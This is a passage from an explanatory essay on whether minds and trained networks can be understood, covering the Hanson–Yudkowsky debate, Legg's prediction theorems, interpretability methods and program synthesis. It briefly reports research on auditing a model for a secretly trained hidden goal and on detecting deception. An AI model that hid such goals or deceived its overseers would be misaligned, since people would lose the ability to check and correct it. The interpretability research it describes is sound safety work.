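Hanson answered that the important change was probably language, which let people pass on what they learned. He argued that people today are far more capable than the first people who could talk because they have inherited much more knowledge. In his later summary, *Debating Yudkowsky* (Hanson, 2011), he added that most of the value of innovation in general comes from many small improvements. He cited a common view among older AI researchers that supposedly new architectures are nearly always rearrangements of old ones, and argued that most successes in AI come when hardware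 becomes cheap enough to run old methods with more computation.

The genome argument puts a limit on what a brain starts with, but not on how much an adult brain contains after decades of experience. So Yudkowsky could be right that the design of a brain is short even if Hanson is right that the finished mind is mostly detail.

Language models roughly fit the view that intelligence depends on a small number of insights about learning. Nearly all of them use one general architecture, the transformer, and the same basic design has learned to translate, write programs and interpret pictures. But the models needed huge amounts of text and computing power, whereas Yudkowsky had estimated that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as capable as a person's.

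A later review on LessWrong, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, mostly sides with Hanson. It argues that the main advance in AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the boom in neural networks, was running a much larger network on graphics chips. It also credits Hanson with foreseeing that AI projects would settle on shared designs, while Yudkowsky had expected them to stay too different to exchange much. A commenter disagreed, arguing that if Hanson had been right, each skill would have needed separate engineering and deep learning would have failed.

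The commenter has a point, since one short learning program acquired all those skills without anyone working out the details of each, and we wouldn't expect that from Hanson's comparison with cities. But the insights behind that program are about how to learn. The transformer's inventors didn't have to understand grammar or chess, and their invention doesn't explain how a trained model handles either. Yudkowsky had hoped for insights into thinking itself, which would also have made the result comprehensible.

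### Legg's theorems

If one short program can learn so much, perhaps a cleverer one could learn anything. Shane Legg examined this possibility in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006). He imagined a program with unlimited time and memory that reads an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and guesses each symbol before seeing it. The program "learns to predict" a sequence if, after some point, it makes no more mistakes.

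To compare sequences, Legg used Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given output:

K(ω) = min { length of q : program q outputs ω }

The sequence 010101... has very low complexity, because a program of a few symbols can produce it. A sequence of a million random coin flips followed by endless 0s has a complexity of about a million, because the program has to include the flips. The exact values depend on the programming language, but changing the language shifts them by at most a fixed amount.

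A complex sequence isn't always hard to predict. A trivial program that always guesses 0 will learn the sequence that starts with a million coin flips, because it makes no mistakes once the flips are over. Legg asked whether some simple program could learn every sequence up to a high level of complexity, and proved that none can. If a predictor p learns all sequences with complexity up to n, then

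K(p) > n − c

where c is a constant that is the same for every p and n. A predictor for everything up to a complexity of a billion bits must itself be about a billion bits long.

The proof uses a sequence designed to defeat the predictor. Run the predictor, see what it guesses, and make the next symbol the opposite. Suppose the predictor guesses 0 at the start and afterwards guesses that the last symbol will repeat:

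| Symbols so far | Guess | Next symbol |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 0 1 | 1 | 0 |

The predictor is wrong every time, although 1010... is about as simple as a sequence can be. In general, a program for the contrary sequence consists of the predictor plus a few lines that run it and reverse its guesses, so the sequence's complexity is at most K(p) + c. That total must be greater than n, because otherwise the contrary sequence would be among those that p is supposed to learn, and p gets every symbol of it wrong. Random guessing doesn't help much, because the contrary program can compute which symbol the predictor gives the lower probability and output it, which leaves the predictor doing no better than chance.

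Solomonoff induction, which the American researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, seems at first to contradict this. It learns to predict every computable sequence, yet its definition fits in a few lines. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (Hutter, 2000) defines the universal probability of a string as the chance that a general-purpose computer, given random coin flips as its program, produces output that begins with that string. The coin flips produce a particular 10-bit program with probability 1/1,024 and a particular 20-bit program with probability of about one in a million, so short explanations count for much more than long ones. The method predicts the next symbol by comparing the probability of the data followed by 0 with that of the data followed by 1.

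No computer can carry this out exactly. Doing so would require knowing what every possible program outputs, and no general procedure can determine whether a program that is still running will ever produce another symbol. This is also why Legg's theorem doesn't apply to Solomonoff induction, since a program can't reverse guesses it can't compute. A universal theory of prediction can be elegant, but Legg showed that no elegant one can be a working program.

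He went on to show that we can't use mathematics to identify the most powerful predictors. If a consistent set of axioms and rules of proof can express statements of the form "p learns every sequence with complexity up to n", it can't prove any of the true ones beyond some value of n. The argument uses a program that goes through all possible proofs, stops at the first one that establishes such a statement for a chosen n, and prints the predictor p. This program is short because it needs only the rules of proof and the number n, and even a number as large as a million takes only about 20 bits to write down. If the search succeeded, the program would be a complete description of p. But by the earlier theorem, p has no description much shorter than n bits, so for large n the search can't succeed.

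Legg put the threshold at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices, or about 125 characters of ordinary text. He concluded that the study of very general prediction would eventually have to become experimental.

These results are less discouraging than they look, mainly because Legg's own paper describes a single short predictor that learns every sequence whose symbols don't take too long to compute. After seeing n symbols, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps, keeps those that have reproduced the data so far, and uses the first of them in a fixed order to predict the next symbol. This works for any sequence that some program can generate fast enough that, from some point on, the nth symbol appears within 2ⁿ steps. At the 100th symbol the limit is 2¹⁰⁰ steps, which would take a computer doing a billion billion steps a second about 40,000 years. A sequence that defeats the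 predictor must exceed the limit infinitely often, so no practical computer could generate one for long.

Legg's theorem therefore doesn't prove that a mind for our world must start out complex. It also concerns the predictor before it has seen any data, so it applies to the learning algorithm, not to what the system has learned. Sutton's claim was about the learned contents, and he wanted the learning methods to be simple, which the theorem allows.

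The short predictor is too slow to be practical. After 100 symbols it has to run about 2¹⁰¹ programs, each for up to 2¹⁰¹ steps, and it starts the search again for the next symbol. A practical system has to store what it has learned in a form it can use quickly, which is one good reason to expect its contents to be large.

### Complex but readable

A large system can still be easy to read. A dictionary holds hundreds of thousands of facts, most of which no formula could predict, so it can't be compressed very far and its Kolmogorov complexity is high. It is still easy to read because a reader can look up "mouse" without thinking about "house".

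Legg's paper contains a stranger example, a predictor that learns every sequence with complexity up to n and is only slightly longer than n bits. Legg constructs it to show that his theorem is close to the best possible. It combines a short program with one enormous number, h, which is the number of programs of up to n bits that produce output forever. The predictor runs all the programs of up to n bits side by side until h of them have produced enough output, then copies one that matches the data. Once the data are long enough, only programs that never stop producing output can be among the h, and the predictor soon settles on a correct one.

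Nearly all of this predictor's complexity is in h. The digits of h look random, and for large n nobody could prove that a particular value is correct, since that would also prove what the predictor can do. But one can explain in a few sentences what h is for and what would happen if it were wrong. The predictor is therefore a comprehensible program, defined as one whose parts have stated functions, even though it is as complex as Legg's theorem requires.

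Ordinary software is less tidy, but people can read it in parts. During the 2011 debate, Hanson said there was already plenty of software people don't understand. An audience member answered that people can still understand it locally, and that programmers had worked out a surprising amount of how Windows operates by taking it apart. Both are right, and how well people can understand a program in parts depends largely on how those parts are connected. Suppose a program has 1,000 parts. If each one interacts with three others, there are 1,500 connections to check, and someone who changes one part needs to look at only three neighbours. If every part interacts with every other, there are 499,500 connections, and a change to one part may affect all the others.

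Whether a mind must be opaque therefore depends more on whether its knowledge divides into parts that interact little than on how much it knows. One could test this in a trained network by proposing a division, changing one part, and measuring how much this affects what the other parts do. The effect should be much smaller than it is between randomly chosen groups of the same size. Someone should also be able to state what each part does, because a network could divide cleanly into parts that no one understands.

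There are reasons to expect learned contents to do worse on this test than software. Programmers divide their code into parts because they couldn't work on it otherwise. Gradient descent changes weights only to reduce error, so it can settle on a tangled solution if that solution gives the right answers. The *If Anyone Builds It* essay suggests that a language model may produce the same behaviour by machinery in a thousand different places. If so, someone who understood one of those places would still know little about the whole.

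Some interactions also come from the subject matter. Someone who learns that a whale is a mammal should change their mind about how it breathes and feeds its young, so a good system can't keep every fact separate. It can still be readable. In Cyc, changing one statement can affect thousands of conclusions, but a reader can trace each effect through the written rules.

The evidence from trained networks is mixed. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* notes that engineers often reuse one network's learned internal representations in another. They can also average the weights of two image generators that were trained further in different ways from the same network, and get a working combination of both. Evidently the contents can survive some outside interference. But engineers can average weights without knowing what any of them does. Interpretability researchers have gone further and found circuits,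 small groups of components that carry out a recognizable step, though so far these cover only a fraction of what any large model does.

### Accuracy and readability

In a 2019 article about high-stakes decisions, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued that simple models often do about as well as complicated ones on data arranged in tables with meaningful columns. She was disputing many engineers' assumption that a readable model will be less accurate.

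One of her examples was COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Rudin and her colleagues used a computer to find a short list of rules for predicting arrests within two years in data from Florida. The list predicts an arrest if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or has more than three previous offences at any age. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. The list was about as accurate as COMPAS, whose makers kept its formula secret.

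Rudin also gave a general reason to expect such results. If many models fit a set of data almost equally well, there is a good chance that at least one of them is simple. This is most likely when the outcome depends partly on luck, as arrests do, because the extra detail in a complicated model then does little to improve its predictions.

Some opacity also has nothing to do with accuracy. *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* (Cofone, 2026), by a legal scholar at the University of Oxford, distinguishes technical complexity from deliberate secrecy and from a lack of training among the people affected. Its main example is nH Predict, a tool that the American health insurer UnitedHealth used to predict how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth fought for years to limit what it had to disclose about the tool, until a court ordered it in March 2026 to hand over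 internal documents. Disclosure can remove this kind of opacity, so it is not evidence about whether intelligence has to be opaque.

Rudin's result doesn't carry over directly to pictures and language, where the complexity is real. People who make a table of defendants have already done much of the thinking by choosing columns such as age and number of offences. A colour photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels is a list of three million numbers, and the brightness of one pixel is almost no help in telling whether the picture contains a cat. A short rule could mention ears and whiskers, but the program would still have to find them in the pixels. Researchers tried to write that step themselves. According to Sutton, early computer vision relied on edges, simple solid shapes and other features that people had designed, and the field has since abandoned them all for learned features that work much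 better.

Rudin and her colleagues have also built image classifiers that show which examples their classifications are based on. One identifies a bird by comparing parts of the picture with parts of training pictures, so a user can see, for instance, that the bird's head resembles the head in a particular training picture. The comparison is useful, but a neural network still determines what counts as a resemblance, and its weights are no easier to read than those of any other network.

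Language has the same problem. "Bank" can mean the side of a river or a place that keeps money, and a system that handles such words has to build its own useful descriptions of the text before any simple rule can apply. Nobody has produced a readable model that comes close to the best networks on these tasks. That might be because none exists, or because people have spent far more on training networks than on looking for one.

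### Is intelligence mysterious only for now?

*If Anyone Builds It*, a 2025 essay by Yudkowsky and Soares, compares today's ignorance about intelligence with vitalism, the belief that chemistry and physics could never explain living things. Respected scientists held this belief for a long time, and the physicist Lord Kelvin still defended a "vital principle" in 1903. The essay argues that people have often assumed that what they didn't yet understand could never be understood, and have usually been wrong. Anyone who calls intelligence permanently incomprehensible would have to believe that scientists a million years from now will know little more about it than we do.

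The essay gives other reasons to think intelligence can be explained. The human brain evolved while people were chipping stone axes, and much the same brain later designed nuclear reactors. Bees, by contrast, build hives but can't build dams. If every task required its own unrelated machinery, people would have needed a new brain area to design reactors, so the essay concludes that there must be some general principle for science to discover. It also describes patients with amnesia who keep telling the same joke in the same words, which suggests that a stable and explicable process chooses the joke. Finally, it lists questions about thinking that researchers have already answered, such as what it means for one hypothesis to be simpler than another, which Solomonoff's theory makes precise.

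Solomonoff's theory describes ideal prediction exactly, but no one can run it. Engineers who want a system that works in a reasonable time still have to find shortcuts suited to the world, and the theory doesn't guarantee that those shortcuts will be few or easy to describe.

Similarly, biologists explained life through chemistry, without the vital force that vitalists believed in, but anyone who expected a short explanation of a whole cell would have been disappointed. Some of the explanation is simple, such as the code by which genes specify proteins, though a human cell also contains thousands of kinds of protein, which interact in ways that researchers are still cataloguing. Sutton and Hanson could accept everything the essay says about vitalism, since they think intelligence contains a great deal of detail, not that it is beyond science.

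Yudkowsky and Soares grant much of this for current systems. They say a language model may have no description that is both short and complete, and that ChatGPT could remain hard to understand after decades of study. They compare such a model to a burning log. People may never be able to predict which splinter will become the first ember to float away, but they know what fire is and how to make and control it.

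The comparison works well for someone who wants to build a new mind from general principles, as Yudkowsky and Soares hope people eventually will, but less well for an AI that wants to improve the mind it already has. To predict the effect of changing a particular group of its own weights, the AI needs to know what those weights do, and a general theory of intelligence may reveal as little about them as chemistry reveals about a particular ember.

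## Can a trained network be read as a program?

People can describe the method of at least one trained network almost completely. The network does addition modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a clock numbered from 0 to 112. After 112 the count returns to 0, so 100 + 50 gives 37. A programmer would write `(a + b) % 113`. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer on this task and worked out its method from its weights.

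The network had a single layer with 512 neurons. It was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorized those and did badly on the rest, but after about 10,000 passes through the data it began to get nearly all the rest right too. Researchers call this kind of late jump "grokking".

### Addition by rotation

The network first turns each number into an angle. It does this at five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, each step of 1 turns a pointer by 14/113 of a circle, or about 44.6°. The number 100 turns it through 1,400/113 circles, and dropping the 12 full circles leaves 44/113, or 140.2°. In the same way, 50 ends up at 22/113 of a circle, or 70.1°. The network stores each angle as two numbers, its cosine and its sine:

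100 → (−0.768, 0.640)
50 → (0.341, 0.940)

Next it adds the angles, using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y
sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y

The results are about −0.86 and −0.50, which are the cosine and sine of 210.3°, or 66/113 of a circle.

The network then scores every possible answer from 0 to 112. If z is the angle for a candidate answer, its score is

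cos(x + y − z) = cos(x + y) · cos z + sin(x + y) · sin z

This reaches its maximum of 1 when z matches x + y. The angle for 37 is exactly 66/113 of a circle, so 37 scores 1. But 45 scores 0.998, because eight more steps of 14/113 make 112/113 of a circle and bring the pointer almost back to where it was. Adding up the scores from all five frequencies solves this problem:

| Frequency | Score of 37 | Score of 36 | Score of 45 |
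|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

The table gives every frequency the same influence, whereas the trained network gives some more than others.

Nanda and colleagues supported this account with several kinds of evidence. The weights that produce the final scores matched sines and cosines at the five frequencies with an error below 0.55%. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula at a single frequency. The most convincing evidence came from changing the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the network much worse, while removing everything else cut its loss (the measure of error used in training) by 70%. Replacing the 433 neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%.

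Seventy-nine neurons don't follow the formula closely, and the predicted cosines leave 5% of the variation in the scores unexplained. But the result comes close to Lillicrap and Kording's standard, because the explanation is enough to write down working weights without training.

Knowing the method also let the researchers watch it form. Between about the 1,400th and 9,400th passes through the data, the network still did badly on unseen pairs, but removing the five frequencies hurt its performance more and more, which showed that it was coming to rely on them. Accuracy on unseen pairs jumped later, as training removed the memorized answers. The change was gradual, though it would have looked sudden from the test results alone. The researchers still had no general way to predict when such a jump would come.

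Some other networks use the same method, but not all do. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes it in an image generator that adds numbers shown as pictures. According to Gyges in *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, large language models seem to do something similar with ordinary sums, placing whole numbers on a circle or a helix and rotating. But *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) notes that this use of waves is specific to modular addition. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports that even modular addition can be solved without trigonometry, by networks that lack attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the text. Researchers therefore can't assume that one network adds the same way as another.

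### Superposition

Most neurons in the addition network serve one function, but a single neuron in a large language model often responds to several things with no obvious connection. One suspected cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. A feature here is anything the network represents, such as whether a text is in French.

Suppose a network has only two internal values in which to store three features. It can give each feature its own direction in the plane, 120° apart:

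A = (1, 0)
B = (−0.5, 0.866)
C = (−0.5, −0.866)

When only A is present, the two values are 1 and 0. To read a feature back, a later part of the network multiplies each value by the matching number in the feature's direction, adds the products, and replaces a negative total with zero. The total is 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C, which becomes zero, so the network recovers all three correctly. When A and B are both present, the values are 0.5 and 0.866, and A and B each come out at half strength.

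The arrangement therefore works well as long as the features seldom occur together. Most features a language model has to represent seldom do, because nearly all of them are absent from any given sentence. With thousands of values instead of two, there is room for a huge number of directions that barely interfere with each other.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Olah and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks do learn to store features this way, and can compute with them while they are in superposition. In similar networks with 1,000 possible features, *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that common features were better represented than rare ones, and that most features were either stored at about full strength or dropped. The amount of superposition depended on weight decay, a training setting that keeps weights small.

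Superposition makes a network hard to read and edit. The first of the two values in the example changes when any of the three features appears, so it has no meaning of its own, and an engineer who adjusts it to weaken A will also affect B and C.

### Sparse autoencoders

To undo superposition, researchers train a second, simpler network called a sparse autoencoder. Its input is a list of activations, the numbers that one layer of the model produces while it processes a piece of text. It tries to rebuild this list as a sum:

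activations ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction, the f in front of it is the strength of that feature in the current text, and b is a constant. The f values can't be negative, and training penalizes both their sum and the rebuilding error. The penalty on the sum pushes most f values to zero, so a few features have to account for each list.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, tried this on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. Their largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token (a word or piece of a word). One feature responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. As Gyges recounts, when the researchers forced this feature to stay on, the model talked about the bridge whether or not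 that made sense. This is good evidence that the feature affects what the model writes rather than merely accompanying it.

In the same work, the rebuilt activations captured at least 65% of the variation in the real ones, leaving up to 35% unaccounted for. The 65% describes the model's internal numbers, so it doesn't mean that the features explain 65% of what the model does. In the largest autoencoder, about 65% of the features were "dead", meaning that they stayed off throughout a sample of ten million tokens. Templeton and colleagues said that their collection of features was incomplete and that they had no rigorous way to check whether it captured the model's computations faithfully.

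An autoencoder may also find features that the network doesn't use. In the example with two values, the correct description of A and B together is 1·A + 1·B, for which the f values total 2. But an autoencoder with a spare feature could give that feature the direction (0.5, 0.866) and describe the same state with a single f of 1. This rebuilds the state just as exactly and has a lower penalty, so if A and B occur together often enough, training will favour an "A-and-B" feature that the network itself doesn't use.

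*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long review of the field, lists further failures. Autoencoders produce duplicate features, split one concept among several features, and find different features when training starts from different random values. The last is a particular problem for reading a network as a program, because if two autoencoders give different vocabularies for the same network, at most one can be the network's own.

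In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published disappointing results from a practical test of sparse autoencoders. The team wanted to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the training examples. Detectors built on sparse-autoencoder features did worse than a linear probe, a single weighted sum of the activations trained for that one purpose. The team decided to give sparse autoencoders lower priority. But a probe can detect only what someone has thought to look for, so autoencoders may still be useful for discovering things nobody expected.

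### Circuit tracing

A list of features is at best a program's vocabulary. Understanding what the program does also requires knowing how features at one stage produce features at the next.

In 2025 Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced circuit tracing for this purpose. They trained a substitute for part of the model, using sparse features to imitate the original layers' output. For a given prompt, they could then calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the next word. When a model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the trace ran from Dallas through features for Texas to Austin. Replacing the Texas features with ones for California changed the answer to Sacramento, as expected if the model uses Texas as an intermediate step.

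Anthropic's researchers said circuit tracing gave them a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, point out that it doesn't fully explain why the model's attention goes to one word rather than another. They also point out that the connections between features are too noisy to read in general, so researchers have to make a new trace for each prompt. This limits what researchers can predict, because a trace is more like a log of a single run than like source code, which a reader can use to work out what a program will do on inputs nobody has tried.

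Trying to cover more cases in one circuit makes it enormous. Gao and colleagues describe an earlier method whose circuits had thousands of features and hundreds of thousands of connections.

### Extracting Python from a network

A more direct approach is to turn the network into ordinary code. Researchers in the 1990s extracted simple machines from small networks. Michaud, Liao and colleagues automated the whole process in *Opening the AI black box* (2024), with a system called MIPS.

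MIPS trains a recurrent network, which reads a list one item at a time and keeps a few internal numbers as its memory. It looks for the smallest network that does the task perfectly, then simplifies the weights. Next it checks whether the memory takes only a limited number of distinct values. When a network had learned to add binary numbers, for example, 10,000 recorded memory states fell into just four tight clusters. Four states are what two bits can represent, so MIPS treated the memory as two bits and searched for the shortest formulas that update them. With clearer names for the variables, which MIPS called by single letters, the core of the resulting program is:

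```
digit = s[i] ^ t[i] ^ carry
carry = s[i] + t[i] + carry > 1
```

Here s and t are the two numbers to add, and ^ means exclusive or. The program adds the way people do on paper, carrying a digit to the next column. Michaud and colleagues could also prove that it adds any two binary numbers correctly, which no amount of testing could have established for the network.

Another MIPS example shows that code isn't automatically readable. One network adds the last five numbers it has seen. Without the step that simplifies the weights, MIPS produced a program with lines such as `next_d = -b+e-x+472` and an output of `-d+483`. With that step, the program keeps the last five numbers and adds them. Both programs are correct Python and give the same answers. The clumsy one reflects an arbitrary choice among equivalent sets of weights, like the rescaling of the exclusive-or network.

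MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. This overstates its success, because the researchers left out every task that the network had failed to learn perfectly. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model of the time, solved 30 of the same tasks from examples, but MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not.

MIPS couldn't extract programs for many very easy tasks, such as finding the largest number so far or checking whether brackets balance. Sometimes noise in the memory spoiled a few entries in the table of states, and one wrong entry was enough to stop MIPS from finding the formula. In other cases, such as finding the most common number, the network kept track of a quantity that varied continuously, so there were no separate states to find. A language model also has to deal with noise and continuous quantities, and it is vastly larger than any network MIPS has read. The paper leaves transformers to future work.

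### Training for readability

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the network readable from the start. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had few connections, which made it harder for the model to spread one concept over many neurons.

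They tested the models on 20 simple choices, such as whether to end quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still do it with everything else held at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Attention heads are components that copy information from earlier words. At the end of the text, one of them uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

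Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, rather than counting brackets directly, and treats a high average as a sign of nesting. The researchers therefore expected the model to fail on long nested lists, because two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 100 give only 0.02. The model did fail on these lists. They could also make it treat a simple list as nested by putting stray open brackets in a comment before the list. Long nested lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability, which suggests that those models use a similar method.

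In this case, only people understood the model in the way that self-improvement would require. A model that understood itself this well could replace the average with a count.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. At a given size, a sparser model has circuits that are easier to read but makes worse predictions. Larger models ease this trade-off, but the researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond some tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect the method to produce a leading model. Interpreting three circuits by hand took about a day each, even though the researchers had chosen circuits that looked simple. Even the bracket circuit was entangled with the rest of the model, since its six main components had 283 connections to other parts.

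*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the analysis to single weights and finds explanations for a substantial share of the nonzero ones in sparse models. The same approach does not work for ordinary models, where one weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each.

To bring some of this readability to ordinary models, Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. They replaced the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark with its signal for a single one and translated that change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to write a single mark. The effect was weaker in a second test. They suggest using such a sparse model for one important matter at a time, such as deception, which would take far less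 work than explaining a whole model.

### Can AI do the reading?

If the explanation of a large model runs to millions of steps, no person will read it, but another AI might. In 2023 OpenAI had GPT-4 write a short description of each neuron in GPT-2, a much smaller and older model. Each description was scored by how well GPT-4 could use it to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to new text. Only a little over 1,000 of the roughly 307,000 neurons got descriptions that scored at least 0.8 out of 1. Superposition would explain many of the low scores, since no short description fits a neuron that does several unrelated things.

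Features give an AI better material for interpreting a network. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate, from 0 to 3, how well passages of text matched a feature's proposed meaning, and found that models of that generation could do this more accurately than earlier ones. Gao and colleagues suspect that a lack of good units to work with now holds automated interpretability back. They hope that sparse circuits will supply some, and say that automation may be the only way to make sense of the very large circuits they expect in more capable models.

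By 2025 AI systems were also choosing what to investigate. Anthropic gave an agent based on Claude several tools, including one for inspecting sparse-autoencoder features, and asked it to find a goal that researchers had secretly trained into another model. A single investigation found the goal 13% of the time, and combining the results of many investigations raised this to 42%. The agent could also question the model directly, so not all of its successes count as reading the network. Ahmed's 2026 test gave Claude only the printed weights of small image classifiers and showed how much harder the task becomes without such tools.

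Automated reading may well progress quickly, because it benefits from every improvement in the models that do it. But someone has to be able to tell a correct explanation from one that is only plausible. A person could check an AI's account of a network without following all of it, by asking the AI to predict how particular changes would affect the network and then making those changes. This would show whether the AI understood the network, but the person would know little more about the network than before. Barez and colleagues treat automation as one of six main directions for the field, and propose safeguards for it and ways to combine it with human analysis.

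### Is the mechanism already known?

Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) think all this effort starts from a mistake. In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, they argue that people do know the mechanism of neural networks "because we designed and built them", and also know what a network is for and which function it is supposed to approximate. They consider talk of black boxes a form of mysticism that helps companies sell AI. They add that pendulums and databases also behave in ways that experts can't predict or control, and nobody concludes that experts don't understand them.

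Interpretability researchers object to saying that neural networks are "built". According to *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), networks are "grown", and because nobody designs their solutions, researchers typically don't know how a model performs a given task. Barez and colleagues write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Gyges observes that engineers usually take a machine apart because its makers kept the design secret, whereas the makers of a neural network have to take it apart themselves.

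The neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of explanation help to locate the disagreement. They are what a system is supposed to achieve, what procedure it uses, and what physical or mathematical parts carry out the procedure. Guest and colleagues are right about the first and third levels. Before anyone analysed the addition network, its makers knew that it added modulo 113 and could list every weight, but they didn't know that its procedure was rotation.

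Understanding a single neuron isn't enough to understand a network, even though the network's procedure follows from its weights. Three neurons together can compute exclusive or, which a single neuron can't, so the interesting part is how they combine. Not knowing the procedure also has practical consequences. Someone who knew the purpose and all the weights of OpenAI's bracket model still couldn't have known that it would fail on long lists without running it on one or working out its method.

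Guest and colleagues have a stronger case against people who treat ignorance of the procedure as a sign of something deeper. Nothing in the work on reading networks suggests that networks contain anything beyond computation. Where researchers have managed to read one, they have found ordinary things like angles, averages and carried digits. Unpredictable behaviour alone also doesn't prove a lack of understanding.

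Some trained networks may have no procedure that anyone could state. Gao and colleagues, like Yudkowsky and Soares, allow that what a capable language model does may have no simple description. Gyges adds that if a system were perfectly optimized, with nothing wasted, the only correct explanation of it would be the whole system. The addition network was far from that limit, since it worked better after the researchers removed everything their explanation left out, but its task already had a short solution.

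Barez and colleagues write that methods for understanding models have fallen behind the models' abilities. They call this the "interpretability gap" and warn that it may widen as models grow. Some researchers whose work they review still aim for a complete account of how a network works, while others have settled for partial knowledge that helps with a particular safety problem, such as monitoring a model or steering it away from certain behaviour. Barez and colleagues say it is not yet clear whether present methods are good enough even for that, particularly for failures such as deception, which behavioural tests can miss.

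## Can a system learn readable programs instead of weights?

MIPS extracted Python from networks that had already learned a task. In program synthesis, a computer starts with a language of basic operations and a few inputs with their correct outputs, and searches directly for a program that fits those examples.

Suppose the language has four operations on small grids:

- `mirror` flips the grid left to right
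- `turn` rotates it a quarter turn clockwise
- `drop` lets every coloured cell fall to the bottom of its column
- `swap` exchanges colours 1 and 2

The task is to find a rule that turns the first grid into the second:

```
1 . .        . . .
. 2 .   →    . . .
. . .        . 2 1
```

No single operation does this. Of the 16 programs with two steps, three do: `mirror, drop`, then `drop, mirror`, and `turn, drop`. The first two always give the same result, because flipping a grid doesn't change which cells share a column. The third is a different rule that happens to agree here, and another example rules it out:

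```
. . .        . . .
1 . .   →    . . 1
2 . .        . . 2
```

On this grid, `turn, drop` would leave 2 and 1 side by side in the bottom row, so only `mirror, drop` remains. This program is comprehensible because anyone can see what it will do to a new grid and what would change without the `mirror`.

Searching for a program is hard because the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. A language with k operations has kⁿ programs of n steps, so 100 operations give 10,000 programs of two steps, 10 billion of five and 10²⁰ of ten. A computer that tests a million programs a second would need about three hours to test all the five-step programs and about three million years to test all the ten-step ones.

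### Growing a library

*DreamCoder* (2020) describes a system that narrows the search in two ways. It builds up a library of operations, which shortens the programs, and it trains a neural network to predict which operations a task is likely to need.

DreamCoder alternates between waking and sleep phases. While awake, it searches for programs that solve its tasks. In one sleep phase, it looks for pieces that recur in the solutions and adds them to the library as new operations. In the other, it generates random programs from the library, runs them, and trains the network to predict which operations produced each result.

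Suppose a ten-step program consists of five pairs of steps, and the library gains each pair as a new operation. The program now has five steps, each chosen from 105 operations, so there are about 13 billion candidates, which the same computer could test in under four hours. If the network instead narrowed the 100 original operations to five plausible ones at each step, there would be fewer than 10 million ten-step programs to test, and the search would take ten seconds.

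DreamCoder worked on eight kinds of task, including editing text, drawing pictures and finding physical laws. It rediscovered standard tools of programming and vector algebra, and used them to express Newton's and Coulomb's laws. People can read its library, but the new operations have no names, so a reader has to work out what each is for. A later system, LILO, had a language model name and describe its new operations. This helped readers, and it also helped the model use the operations better when it wrote new programs.

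### A language model as the programmer

A language model trained on a great deal of code can propose whole programs that are likely to make sense. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, by Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, describes FunSearch, a system that uses a model this way, which Google DeepMind announced in 2023. FunSearch shows the model some of the best programs so far and asks for a better one. A separate program runs and scores each new attempt, and good ones go into later prompts. The search can tolerate nonsense from the model because nonsense scores badly.

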